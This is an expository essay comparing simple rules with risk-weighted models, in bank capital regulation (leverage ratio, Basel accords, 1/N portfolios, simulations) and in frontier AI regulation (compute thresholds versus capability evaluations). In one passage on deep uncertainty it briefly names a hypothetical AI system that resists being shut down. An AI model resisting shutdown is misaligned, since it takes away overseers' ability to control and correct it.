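# Simple Rules and Risk-Sensitive Models in Bank and Frontier AI Regulation

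## Capital ratios, training compute and deep uncertainty

Regulators can decide how strictly to treat a firm or product in two broad ways. They can apply a simple rule based on an easily measured quantity, such as a bank's total size, or use a risk-sensitive model that weights many details by how dangerous the modeller judges each to be. Bank supervisors have used both for decades, and since the 2008 financial crisis they have argued about which works better. A similar argument has begun over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time.

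The case for simple rules draws heavily on *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), by Haldane and Madouros, two Bank of England officials. They reported that, among about 100 of the world's largest banks, a crude measure of capital had separated the banks that failed in the crisis from the survivors better than the official, risk-weighted measure. They attributed this to how little anyone can know about a financial crisis in advance. If they were right, crude measures might also work better wherever else regulators face dangers with little history. Some AI rules already rely on one, the amount of computation used to train a model.

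### Equity and the two capital ratios

A bank's assets are what it owns and what others owe it, such as loans, bonds and cash. The bank funds them partly with borrowed money, mainly deposits, and partly with equity, which belongs to its shareholders. Equity is the core of what regulators call capital. *Bank capital and liquidity* (Farag, Harland and Nixon, 2013) explains that capital is a form of funding, which matters because it can absorb losses, and warns against picturing it as money in a vault, as people often do when they speak of banks "holding" capital. Suppose a bank has made loans of 100, using 95 from depositors and 5 from shareholders. If borrowers default on 3, the assets fall to 97 and the shareholders bear the whole loss, because the bank still owes its depositors 95. If borrowers default on 6, the assets fall to 94, less than the bank owes, and the bank is insolvent.

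A supervisor who wants to know whether a bank has enough equity has to compare it with something. The leverage ratio compares it with everything the bank owns:

Leverage ratio = equity ÷ total assets

The risk-weighted capital ratio first multiplies each class of asset by a risk weight, a percentage that is lower for assets judged safer:

Risk-weighted capital ratio = equity ÷ (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ)

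Here A₁ to Aₙ are the amounts the bank holds in each asset class, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. If every weight is 100%, the second formula becomes the first. The leverage ratio is thus the special case in which the regulator treats all assets alike, and Haldane and Madouros liken it to the investor's habit of splitting money equally among all available assets. The legal versions are more complicated than these formulas because lawmakers must also decide what counts as capital and how to treat off-balance-sheet commitments. The terminology can also be confusing, since a "highly leveraged" bank has a low leverage ratio.

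Two invented banks show how far the measures can disagree. Each has assets of 100.

| | Risk weight | Bank A | Bank A, weighted | Bank B | Bank B, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 0% | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mortgages | 50% | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Corporate loans | 100% | 20 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Total assets | | 100 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Equity | | 4 | | 8 | |
| Leverage ratio | | 4% | | 8% | |
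| Risk-weighted capital ratio | | 10% | | 8% | |

Bank A is stronger by the risk-weighted ratio, but Bank B is stronger by the leverage ratio and has twice as much equity. Which bank a depositor should prefer depends on whether the weights are right. Suppose a recession destroys 5% of the value of corporate loans, 2.5% of the value of mortgages and none of the value of government bonds, in exact proportion to the weights. Bank A loses 2 of its 4 in equity, or 50%, and Bank B loses 5 of its 8, or 62.5%, so the risk-weighted ratio ranked them correctly.

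Suppose that mortgages do much worse than anyone expected and lose 10%, while corporate loans lose 5% as before. Bank A loses 5, which is more than its equity, and fails. Bank B also loses 5 but has 3 left. A smaller error in the weights would have been enough to reverse the ranking, because Bank A's risk-weighted ratio is below Bank B's at any mortgage weight above 75%.

### Basel I, II and III

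The weights come from the Basel Committee, which the central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries set up at the end of 1974 and whose members agree to put its standards into effect at home. Its first accord, *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), now known as Basel I, set a minimum of 8% for the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets. It was about 30 pages long and had five weights from 0% to 100%, so a supervisor could work out the ratio by hand. A 1996 amendment let banks use their own statistical models, known as internal models, to calculate the capital they needed against losses in financial markets. Basel II (2004, 347 pages) extended internal models to credit risk, the risk that borrowers fail to repay, and encouraged banks to adopt them by offering lower capital charges. Haldane and Madouros estimate that the number of calculations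 for a large bank rose from single figures to several million. The Basel Committee itself says that many people lost faith in banks' reported risk-weighted ratios at the peak of the crisis. Basel III (2010, 616 pages in total) required more and better capital and added a leverage ratio. In 2017 the Committee completed the package with an output floor, which stops the result of an internal model from falling below a set share of the result under the regulator's fixed weights.

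So the Committee kept the risk-weighted ratio and added the leverage ratio as a backstop. Supervisors still use both. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* reaffirms a benchmark of around 13% of risk-weighted assets for the banking system and reports on a review of the leverage ratio. In *Regulatory complexity, uncertainty, and systemic risk*, Trapanese (2022), writing from the Bank of Italy, describes the trade-off between simple and complex rules, both of which banks adapt to. Simple rules are transparent and harder to game, but they may measure risk badly. Complex rules can follow risk more closely, but their models are more likely to fail.

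### Risk and uncertainty

The argument that a cruder measure can help, even though it discards information, begins with the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), he distinguished risk from uncertainty, two terms often used interchangeably in everyday speech. Under risk, the decision-maker knows how outcomes are distributed, either by reasoning, as with dice, or by counting, as with the bottles that burst in a champagne factory. The factory's manager can't predict which bottles will burst but knows roughly how many will, and can treat the loss as a running cost. Under uncertainty, the decision-maker does not know the distribution.

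A risk weight makes sense under risk, when probabilities can be estimated from data. A 50% weight on mortgages implies that they are about half as dangerous as corporate loans, and a statistician can check that claim in ordinary years, when a large bank sees thousands of defaults. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021), a collaboration between central bank economists and psychologists, gives several reasons to treat financial crises as a case of uncertainty instead. Crises are rare and economists understand their causes poorly, so a new insight can sharply change the estimated probability. Small differences can also have large effects. Two banks that look identical may do very different damage when they fail, depending on where each sits in the network of lending between banks. Finally, people in a financial system act on beliefs that change as events unfold,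 so a relationship measured in one decade may not hold in the next.

The shortage of precedents is the easiest of these points to accept, because anyone can count the crises in the data. Haldane and Madouros note that a typical credit-risk model draws on 20 to 30 years of observations, which is barely one crisis cycle. It is less clear how far the other points rule out statistical models of finance. Aikman and colleagues mention that epidemics also have tipping points, yet epidemiologists still model them. But the shortage of data alone makes a weight for crisis losses much less reliable than a weight for the losses of a normal year, and crisis losses are the ones that cause banks to fail in large numbers.

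Researchers disagree about what this distinction implies for the design of rules. Under pure risk, the best policy responds to every relevant detail, because each detail improves the forecast. Haldane and Madouros argue that under uncertainty, complex environments often call for simple rules, which are less vulnerable to ignorance. Aikman and colleagues argue more cautiously that simple methods sometimes do better and should complement complex ones.

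AI policy writers have taken up the same distinction. According to *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025), discussions of risk regulation for AI are often about uncertainty, since nobody can put a number on the chance of, say, a system that resists being shut down. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think that Knight's term, "uncertainty", is too mild. A drug regulator worried about liver damage knows what it is, how to detect it and how harmful it is, but not how likely it is at a given dose. With frontier AI, they argue, analysts cannot even list all the harms whose probabilities they would like to estimate. Where analysts have named a harm, such as a biological weapon made with an AI model's help, they may still be unable to say what the weapon would look like or how an attacker would use it. "Deep uncertainty" is a convenient name for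 situations in which nobody knows the probabilities of the outcomes and perhaps nobody can list the outcomes.

The claim about deep uncertainty concerns only AI harms that would be the first of their kind, for which there can be no record of past frequency. It does not cover harms such as a customer-service model's mistakes, which a company can count after running the model for a year.

Deep uncertainty does not necessarily call for simple rules, however. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the uncertainty is deep but recommend something close to the opposite of simple rules. They want teams to write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and insurance underwriters to estimate the probability and losses of each. Their model is an exercise under a United States terrorism insurance programme, in which the government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an invented car bomb that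 spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. To make up for the fact that nobody had ever seen such an event, the scenario specified the street corner, the quantity of explosive and the direction of the wind. The two camps disagree in large part about whether this kind of detail improves a judgement or only makes it look better.

### Training compute and capability evaluations

Developers build an AI model by adjusting an enormous number of numerical settings until the model's output fits a very large body of text or other data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act singles out models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Training compute appeals to regulators because, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), it is relatively easy to measure. Like a bank's total assets,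 it is a single number that one can find without predicting what the model will do in the world.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. For example, it might test whether a model would substantially help an amateur build a biological weapon or enable a catastrophic cyberattack, two of the abilities that Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* warns about. Such a test comes much closer to measuring what regulators care about, but it also involves many more choices: which dangers to test for, who does the testing, how long they get and how much of the model they may inspect. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes counting one hour of testing by someone with full access to a model's internals as five hours by someone who can only send it queries. Mehta describes the figures as placeholders, but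 they illustrate how much a test result may depend on the conditions of the test.

### The proposed analogy

A compute tier, which sorts models by the amount of compute used to train them, corresponds to the leverage ratio, and a capability evaluation corresponds to the risk-weighted capital ratio. A leverage ratio counts a government bond the same as a doubtful loan, just as a compute tier counts an operation the same whether it teaches a model to write verse or teaches it virology. Risk weights and capability evaluations try to account for such differences, but both can go wrong if the assessors have too little experience of the danger in question. The hypothesis is that under deep uncertainty a compute tier may serve regulators better than a finer assessment, for the same reason that the leverage ratio may have served better in 2008.

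Other writers draw the parallel with banking differently. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) likens the problems of governing AI to those of risk-weighted capital requirements, which also involve compromises between measurability, gaming and enforcement. Mehta multiplies a model's training compute by two factors, each between 0 and 1, for the model's autonomy and reach, and calls the result an analogue of risk-weighted assets. This conflicts less than it seems with comparing compute to a bank's total assets. If both factors equal 1, the result is simply the compute, just as risk-weighted assets equal total assets when every weight is 100%. The open question is whether regulators know enough to set the factors.

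The analogy between capital ratios and compute tiers is imperfect. The numerator of a capital ratio is the equity that absorbs losses, but a compute tier measures only the size of an undertaking and has no equivalent measure of protection. Mehta adds that AI capability has no accounting identity for an auditor to check. Compute and capability thresholds also serve different purposes. A bank must satisfy both of its ratios at once, whereas *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* says compute should not replace capability thresholds and advises against letting it feed directly into high-stakes decisions. On that view, compute identifies the models that deserve closer examination through evaluations.

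The hypothesis could fail in banking if the leverage ratio's success in 2008 turns out to be slight, or if it depended on many of the banks not yet having to meet a leverage requirement. It could also fail for AI because compute is a worse proxy for danger than assets are for losses. Leaving aside off-balance-sheet commitments, a bank with assets of 100 can lose at most 100 on them, whereas a FLOP count sets no upper limit on the harm a model could cause.

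## Why ignoring information can improve a prediction

Banks and supervisors have to estimate risk weights from past losses. When the record is short, these estimates can be so inaccurate that equal weights, which need no estimating, predict better. The argument is statistical and applies outside banking, and psychologists and investment researchers had tested it before regulators took it up.

### Bias, variance and noise

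Statisticians split the expected error of a prediction into three parts:

Prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Fitting the same kind of model to many samples from the same source would usually produce a different model each time. Bias is the gap between the average of these models and the truth. Variance is how widely the models scatter around that average. Noise is error that no model can remove, such as faulty measurement. In practice, a forecaster has one sample and gets one of the scattered models, not their average, so a method that is right on average can still forecast badly.

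Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) illustrate this in *Homo Heuristicus* with an invented location where the daily temperature over a year follows a smooth curve, a polynomial of degree 3. They drew samples of 30 noisy readings from this curve, fitted polynomials of various degrees to each sample, and measured how well each one predicted the temperature over the whole year. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line. Each further degree adds one more number to estimate and lets the curve bend once more.

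Degree 3 predicted best, as expected, because the true curve has that degree. Straight lines and degree-2 curves cannot follow it, so they are biased. Higher-degree polynomials are unbiased because they can match a degree-3 curve exactly if their extra terms are zero. Yet the error grew with each degree above 3, and even the biased degree-2 curve predicted better than the degree-10 curve. The degree-10 curve had 11 numbers to estimate from 30 readings, so it overfitted, meaning that it fit random ups and downs that did not recur.

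Aikman and colleagues reprint the example and say it is based on London's temperatures in 2000, but Gigerenzer and Brighton used those data in a separate test, where a degree-4 polynomial predicted best. In that test too, as the curves became more flexible, they always fitted the 30 readings better, but their error in predicting new readings first fell and then rose.

A simple invented case shows where the balance tips. Two classes of loan lose 2% and 3% a year on average. A crude rule treats both as losing 2.5%, so it is always wrong by 0.5 percentage points, and its squared error is 0.25. A finer rule takes each class's own average over the past n years. It has no bias, but if yearly losses vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 points, its variance is 4 ÷ n. The finer rule therefore wins only with more than 16 years of data. In general it needs

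n > σ² ÷ d²

years, where σ is the standard deviation of yearly losses and d is the error the crude rule makes by ignoring the difference. Doubling σ raises the requirement to 64 years. If the two classes lose 1% and 4% instead, d is 1.5 and two years are enough.

The same trade-off arises when a forecaster has to weight several clues, which is closer to what a risk-weighted ratio does. Gigerenzer and Brighton report 20 comparisons between multiple regression, which estimates the best weight for each clue, and tallying, which counts every clue equally. One task was to judge which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Regression fitted the data it was built on more closely, but tallying predicted new cases more accurately on average. Gigerenzer and Brighton leave open which environments suit each method.

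### Equal-weighted portfolios

The best-known financial example is an investor dividing money among N assets. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz worked out the best division for someone who cares about the average and variance of returns. The calculation, usually called mean-variance optimization, needs the expected return and variance of each asset and the covariance of every pair. That means estimating 350 numbers for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. The 1/N rule puts an equal share in each asset, so it requires no estimates.

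DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, compared this rule with 14 optimizing models on seven sets of monthly returns. They scored each portfolio on months not used to choose it, using three measures: the return per unit of volatility (the Sharpe ratio), the guaranteed return an investor would accept in its place, and the amount of trading. None of the 14 models was consistently better than 1/N. They also calculated that, for figures typical of US shares, the basic Markowitz method would need more than 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months with 50. Investors normally use 60 or 120 months.

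An example from the same paper shows how a small error can distort a portfolio. Two assets each have an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio holds half in each. If the investor mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the formula recommends holding 635% of the portfolio in the first asset and minus 535% in the second, which means borrowing and selling that much of it. The portfolio's true expected return is still 8%, but its volatility rises from about 20% to about 26%. Investors should expect errors much larger than one percentage point, because at 20% volatility, an average based on ten years of returns has a standard error of about 6 points. Reducing that to 1 point would take 400 years of returns.

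DeMiguel and colleagues find that errors in expected returns harm a portfolio's performance much more than errors in covariances. Curran and Zalla (2020), in *Can Volatility Solve the Naive Portfolio Puzzle?*, note that strategies based on variances alone avoid the errors in expected returns. Of the 14 models DeMiguel and colleagues tested, the one with the best Sharpe ratios ignored expected returns, but it also ruled out selling borrowed assets. Its lead over 1/N was not statistically significant in any of the seven datasets.

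This limits how far the result applies to banks. Haldane and Madouros reason that if a complex asset-pricing model needs 250 years of data, it is hard to imagine how much a bank's millions of parameters would need. However, the optimizers do poorly mainly because expected returns on shares are hard to estimate, and a capital rule requires estimates of default rates and losses instead. The 250-year figure therefore cannot simply be applied to banks. But default rates are also hard to estimate, because safe borrowers default so rarely that a few calm years of data contain almost no information about their risk.

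Several writers have defended optimization. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blamed optimization's poor results on estimating expected returns from short, recent samples, which often produces implausible figures. They found that with longer samples, or even simple but plausible assumptions about returns, optimized portfolios usually beat equal-weighted ones. Benefits Canada, a trade publication that cites their paper, argues that 1/N leaves out essential investment knowledge and that basic tools and reasonable intuition can do much better. These defences fit the bias-variance account quite well, because longer samples reduce variance, as does replacing a noisy estimate with a sensible assumption.

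The defence has not settled the matter. In *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N*, Li found that a group of Markowitz rules significantly outperformed 1/N in no more than 10% of datasets, and that most of the rules did significantly worse than 1/N across all the datasets together. Li attributes the difference between these results and more favourable ones to sample selection, so the choice of datasets can determine which rule performs better. In *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, Yuan and Zhou regard the amount of data required as a serious problem for investment theory and list several later attempts to overcome it.

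Popular accounts tend to be simpler than this. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, quotes one in which investors with 50 funds must wait until about the year 2500 for mathematical optimization to outperform 1/N, and observes that the academic research behind it is less clear-cut. DeMiguel and colleagues propose 1/N as a benchmark that a more sophisticated method should have to beat, and say explicitly that they are not recommending it as a strategy.

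### Simulated asset prices

With real returns nobody knows the true model, so one can always suspect that the complex models lost because they were the wrong ones. Haldane and Madouros removed this doubt by inventing an asset whose volatility followed a formula they had chosen, known as GARCH(3,3). In a GARCH model, today's variance is a constant plus a weighted sum of recent squared price shocks and recent variances:

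σ²ₜ = ω + α₁ε²ₜ₋₁ + … + αₚε²ₜ₋ₚ + β₁σ²ₜ₋₁ + … + βₚσ²ₜ₋ₚ

Here ε is a price shock, and ω, the α's and the β's are the numbers to estimate. The true model had p = 3, so it had seven of these numbers. Haldane and Madouros generated 100,000 random price series from it. They then forecast volatility with models ranging from GARCH(1,1), with three numbers to estimate, to GARCH(5,5), with 11, using samples of 20 to 250,000 days.

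With less than about two years of data, the simple model forecast better than the true one. The true model forecast better only with more than 100,000 days (400 years) of data, and the simple model was not materially worse until the sample reached about 1,000 years. So even an investor who knew the correct form of the model would usually have done as well with a cruder one, because they would still have had to estimate the correct model's parameters from the data.

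Haldane and Madouros call the experiment only illustrative, and two features of its design bias its result in opposite directions. The GARCH(1,1) model belongs to the same family as the true one, so it has little bias. A simple model that left out something important would have fallen behind much sooner. On the other hand, the artificial prices had fewer extreme movements than real US shares, and extreme movements make estimation harder. Since no market follows an unchanging formula for 400 years, the figure only indicates how hard the estimation is.

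They also ran two tests on real prices, forecasting value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only a set share of the time, such as one period in 20. If a model is accurate, actual losses exceed its forecasts about that often. In the first test, they forecast the risk of a portfolio of three commodities from 1970 to 2010, using monthly prices going back to 1890. Models that simply averaged past variances and covariances were materially more accurate than a complex GARCH model when each had 20 to 30 years of data, and at least as accurate with 75 years. In the second, they drew portfolios of two to 100 shares from a pool of 200 and forecast their risk from 2005 to 2012. The simple and complex models performed about equally for two or three shares, and the simple model's advantage grew with portfolio size. The share test covers only one major crisis, so it is weaker evidence than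 the number of portfolios might suggest.

### A simulation of capital rules

Aikman and colleagues tested three actual capital rules on simulated histories of corporate loans. They started with the rating agency Moody's record of how many corporate bonds of each credit rating defaulted each year from 1920 to 2011, which shows long calm periods and occasional clusters of defaults. They cut the record into overlapping ten-year blocks, drew blocks at random and joined them into 100 histories of 100,000 years each. Using whole blocks kept bad years next to one another and preserved the tendency of defaults to rise across different grades at the same time. They applied the rules to an imaginary bank with a mix of loans resembling those of four large British banks in 2012.

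In each simulated year they calculated the capital the bank would need under each rule:

- Basel I required £8 for every £100 of corporate loans, whatever the borrower's rating.
- The standardized approach of Basel II required £1.60 for the best ratings (AAA to AA), £4 for A, £8 for BBB and BB, and £12 for anything lower.
- The internal model took the average default rate of each grade over the previous five years and put it into a Basel II formula, which should produce enough capital for all but one year in 1,000.

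The formula's capital requirement is very sensitive to recent default rates. If a defaulted loan loses 45% of its value and the loan has 2.5 years to run, a bank that estimates a default rate of 1% a year must hold about £7.40 of capital per £100 lent. At an estimate of 0.1%, it must hold about £2.40. A few years with few defaults can therefore remove most of the required capital that protects the bank when defaults rise.

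The table shows the share of years in which losses exceeded the required capital, and the average capital left after losses per £100 of loans.

| Loan grade | Years of failure, internal model | Basel I | Standardized | Capital left over, internal model | Basel I | Standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2.4% | 0% | 0% | £1.20 | £8.00 | £1.60 |
| A | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | £1.40 | £8.00 | £4.00 |
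| BBB | 1.7% | 0% | 0% | £3.00 | £7.90 | £7.90 |
| BB | 3.1% | 0% | 0% | £6.60 | £7.50 | £7.50 |
| B | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0% | £10.10 | £6 | £10.40 |
| CCC to C | 6.4% | 30% | 18.7% | £16.60 | £6 | £8.80 |
| Whole portfolio | 1% | 0% | 0% | £4 | £8 | £6 |

For the whole portfolio, the internal model failed in about 1% of years, ten times as often as its designers intended. The simpler rules never failed. But Aikman and colleagues add that the internal model required only about two-thirds as much capital, and a bank with less capital will fail more often. The difference in failure rates is therefore weak evidence about which rule allocates capital better.

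The B-rated loans suggest that the timing of required capital matters as well as the amount. For these loans, the internal model required more capital than Basel I on average, yet it failed about 50% more often, and its total shortfall was about four times as large, because it required the capital at the wrong times. The requirement rose sharply after a wave of defaults, when much of the damage had been done, and fell again once the bad years were outside the five-year window.

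To test this, Aikman and colleagues rescaled the standardized weights for each grade so that, over the whole simulation, they required the same average capital as the internal model. The rescaled weights still did better. This is the most important check in the exercise, but it slightly favors the fixed rule, because finding the right scale requires knowing the average over 100,000 years, which no regulator does, whereas the internal model used only the last five years of data. The check does show that fluctuations in the model's requirements did harm, separately from the harm done by the requirements being too low.

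They also varied how often extreme years occurred in an artificial process, keeping its mean and variance constant. Statisticians say a distribution with many extreme outcomes has fat tails. The internal model tended to do worse as the tails grew fatter, since a short sample from such a process usually contains few extreme years, if any.

For the riskiest loans, rated CCC to C, the ranking reversed. Basel I failed in 30% of years and the standardized rule in almost 19%, against about 6% for the internal model, which required two to three times as much capital. The fixed charges of £8 and £12 were far too low for borrowers who default so often. Fat tails do not explain the reversal, because defaults in this grade had fatter tails than those of the B-rated loans. In terms of the error formula, the bias of the crude rules exceeded the variance of the model. These loans are a small part of a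 typical bank's business, as grades AA to B made up about 98% of the corporate lending of major British banks, but a flat charge would have left a bank that specialized in them with far too little capital.

The internal model did much better with roughly 20 years of data instead of five, failing only about once in 1,000 years on an average portfolio, as intended. Five years was the minimum Basel II allowed, and a bank with a longer record had to use it if the data were relevant. The simulation's headline figure therefore describes only the weakest internal model the rules permitted. The simulation also leaves out the possibility that banks choose their models to obtain lower requirements, which would count against internal models.

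Even twenty years may not be enough. Every simulated history consists of blocks from the same 92 years, so the underlying process never changes permanently, and a longer average always comes closer to the truth. In a real economy, old data may describe conditions that no longer exist.

### Shrinkage as an alternative to ignoring data

Estimates from small samples may still be worth using, even though all this evidence counts against trusting them. Statisticians have long used shrinkage, which pulls a noisy estimate part of the way towards a safer default value. *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) used this idea to challenge the claim that ignoring information is an advantage in itself. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is what one believes before seeing the data, and a stronger prior takes more data to change. The paper proved that tallying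 and some similar rules are equivalent to Bayesian models with infinitely strong priors. Ordinary regression is at the opposite extreme, with no prior. In the paper's simulations, the best predictions came from models in between, which reduced the influence of the data without eliminating it.

The two classes of loan from the earlier example show why. With 16 years of data, the crude rule and the finer rule both have a squared error of 0.25. A forecaster who takes the midpoint between their two answers halves the bias and also halves the scatter, so the squared error is 0.0625 + 0.0625, or 0.125. The best weight to put on the data is

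w = d² ÷ (d² + σ²/n)

which approaches 0 when data are scarce and 1 when they are plentiful. The crude rule is the case w = 0. A method that is free to choose w can therefore never do worse than the crude rule, provided it chooses correctly.

This objection shows that ignorance is not helpful in itself. But it holds only if w is chosen well, and the best w depends on d and σ. A forecaster who knew those would have little left to estimate. DeMiguel and colleagues tested several optimizing models with Bayesian shrinkage, and these did not consistently beat 1/N either. In simulated data, the models designed to cope with estimation error only moderately reduced the amount of data needed to beat 1/N. So a well-chosen prior is better than discarding data, but when data are scarce, a forecaster may have little basis for choosing one well.

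Even a rough mixture, such as a model with a floor under its estimates, can work. Aikman and colleagues had removed a 0.03% floor on the estimated default rate from their main simulation, and restoring it materially improved the internal model's results for loans rated BB and above. They then tried setting a floor for each grade at half its historical default rate. With this floor, the internal model never failed on loans rated AA to B and generally needed less capital than the standardized approach. For CCC loans, the floor reduced both the number and the size of failures by about a third. Such a floor works like a crude prior. It has no effect in most years but raises the estimate when a calm period has pushed it implausibly low. The output floor in Basel III applies a similar limit to the model's result instead of its inputs.

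### When simple rules win and when they lose

A shortage of data is the clearest condition in favour of a simple rule, but the threshold varies. It was about 20 years of data for corporate loans, 250 for a portfolio of 25 shares and 400 for the simulated prices. The relevant measure is how much independent evidence the sample contains about what is being predicted. A bank can learn a lot about its borrowers from ten thousand mortgages that go bad in the same recession, but together they are close to a single observation of a recession.

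Fat tails make a sample less informative, because the rare years that matter most are likely to be missing from it. Estimating more parameters from the same data leaves less data for each one, which is why the simple model's advantage grew with the number of shares in Haldane and Madouros's test. Early research on tallying, which Gigerenzer and Brighton summarize, found three other conditions that favour equal weights: the outcome is hard to predict even with the best weights, there are no more than about ten cases for each clue, and the clues are correlated. Correlated clues carry much of the same information, so getting their relative weights wrong has little effect on the prediction.

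Simple rules tend to predict better under these conditions, but not always. Gigerenzer and Brighton tested a rule called take-the-best, which chooses between two options using the most reliable clue that distinguishes them and ignores the rest. In an artificial environment where theory shows the rule has no bias, it still predicted less accurately than a more elaborate version of itself, which had lower variance there. A rule that is simple to state can still be sensitive to the sample, for instance when its user has to estimate which clue is the most reliable.

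Simple rules predict worse than complex models when the differences they ignore are large and there are enough data to measure them. This also happens when the differences are so large that even a poor estimate captures most of them, as with the CCC loans. DeMiguel and colleagues identify similar conditions for optimization to beat 1/N: a long sample, few assets, and a best possible portfolio much better than the equal-weighted one. Simple rules have the advantage when a complex model depends on a recent period that happens to be unrepresentative. Aikman and colleagues consider complex models suitable where information is plentiful and the process behind the data is stable, but think it unclear whether many real bank portfolios meet that description.

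Both kinds of rule can fail after a structural break, a lasting change in the process that produces the data. A model with a 20-year window keeps averaging in outdated data for two decades. A five-year window adapts sooner, but it has the instability that caused the failures in the simulation. A fixed weight does not adjust until regulators change it, so a 50% weight on mortgages stays at 50% even if lenders begin giving them to people who cannot repay. The overall level of capital that a simple rule requires is just as rigid. Aikman and colleagues stress that they compared only the relative merits of the weights, and that Basel I, which did so well in their simulation, had left the real banking system dangerously short of capital before 2008.

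## Whether the leverage ratio predicted bank failures better

The leverage ratio owes its reputation to data on real banks rather than simulations. Haldane and Madouros took about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, and compared their capital ratios at that date with whether they failed in the crisis. They counted a bank as failed if it needed government intervention or entered resolution, the official procedure for winding up or restructuring a failing bank. By that definition, 37 failed.

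### The largest banks in the 2008 crisis

The failed banks' leverage ratios were, on average, 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors'. The difference was significant at the 1% level, meaning that chance alone would produce one this large in fewer than 1 in 100 samples. The two groups' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly.

Haldane and Madouros also ran logit regressions, which estimate how the odds of failure vary with each predictor. Their coefficients imply that an extra percentage point on the leverage ratio was associated with about 31% lower odds of failure. An extra point on the risk-weighted ratio was associated with about 15% lower odds, an estimate they could not distinguish from zero. With both ratios in the same regression, the figures were about 30% for the leverage ratio and 7% for the risk-weighted ratio. The leverage ratio remained statistically significant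 after they controlled for differences between countries in economic growth, borrowing from abroad and bank lending relative to GDP.

These estimates are closer together than the labels "significant" and "not significant" suggest. Their standard errors are consistent with a reduction in the odds of 11% to 46% for the leverage ratio, and with a range from a 31% reduction to a 6% increase for the risk-weighted ratio. The units also differ. Total assets are normally larger than risk-weighted assets, so a bank needs more new equity to raise its leverage ratio by one point than to raise its risk-weighted ratio by the same amount.

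A further test on 45 of the banks avoids the problem of units by comparing how well each measure explains which banks failed. It uses McFadden's R², where 0 means the measure does no better than the average failure rate. The official risk-weighted ratio scored 0.02, and the leverage ratio, with the same definition of capital, scored 0.18. The stock-market value of a bank's equity divided by its total assets scored 0.22, which is the basis for the speech's claim that the simplest measure had about ten times the explanatory power of the most complex one. Most of the gain from 0.02 to 0.22 came from dropping the risk weights rather than from using market values.

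### Choosing a cutoff

The speech drew on early results from a larger project, which Aikman and colleagues published in 2021. Because both sets of results cover largely the same banks and the same crisis, the second is more a refinement of the first than an independent confirmation. The 2021 version covers 116 banks in 25 countries. Of these banks, 42 failed between 2007 and the end of 2009, and 74 survived.

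Deciding which banks had failed took some judgement, because governments rescued many that would otherwise have defaulted. The standard classification counts a bank as failed if it clearly defaulted, was nationalized, or showed at least three of six signs of distress, such as heavy emergency lending, state guarantees or large official purchases of its assets. "Failure" in this test therefore partly reflects what governments chose to do. Aikman and colleagues departed from the standard classification for five banks and had to use other sources to classify another ten.

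For each indicator they looked for the cutoff that best separated the two groups. They scored every possible cutoff with a loss function, a formula that turns the two kinds of mistake into one number:

Loss = 0.5 × (false alarm rate − hit rate)

The hit rate is the share of failed banks that the rule flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of surviving banks that it flags. Lower scores are better, and a perfect rule, with a hit rate of 1 and no false alarms, scores −0.5. A rule that flags every bank scores 0, as does a rule that flags none.

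The best cutoff for the leverage ratio was 4.15%. Flagging every bank below it gives a hit rate of 74% and a false alarm rate of 35%, for a loss of −0.20. If all 116 banks had usable data, the rule would have flagged about 31 of the 42 banks that failed and 26 of the 74 that survived. Slightly more than half of the 57 or so flagged banks would then have failed, as would nearly one in five of the others.

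The table compares this with other indicators. Wholesale funding is money a bank borrows from financial institutions and markets instead of ordinary depositors, and lenders can withdraw it quickly in a panic.

| Indicator at end-2006 | Median, failed banks | Median, surviving banks | Best cutoff | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 3.46% | 4.69% | below 4.15% | −0.20 |
| Market value of equity ÷ total assets | 8.07% | 11.93% | below 10.14% | −0.20 |
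| Amount of wholesale funding | $264bn | $122bn | above $177bn | −0.20 |
| Loans ÷ deposits | 1.69 | 1.19 | above 1.42 | −0.17 |
| Market value of equity ÷ risk-weighted assets | 16.82% | 21.12% | below 16.82% | −0.15 |
| Risk-weighted capital ratio | 7.89% | 8.34% | below 8.72% | −0.11 |
| Liquid assets ÷ total assets | 0.04 | 0.06 | below 0.04 | −0.07 |

The risk-weighted ratio's loss of −0.11 means that its hit rate exceeded its false alarm rate by only about 22 percentage points, compared with 39 for the leverage ratio. The best cutoff for the risk-weighted ratio, 8.72%, is above the median for banks that survived the crisis, so it flags more than half of them. A supervisor using risk-weighted ratios would have had to accept many more false alarms to match the leverage ratio's hit rate.

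The absolute scores are probably too high, since Aikman and colleagues chose each cutoff and scored it on the same banks. This affects both ratios, so it matters less for the comparison between them. American banks may also report some derivatives net, which makes their total assets look smaller, but adjusting for this accounting difference did not materially change the findings.

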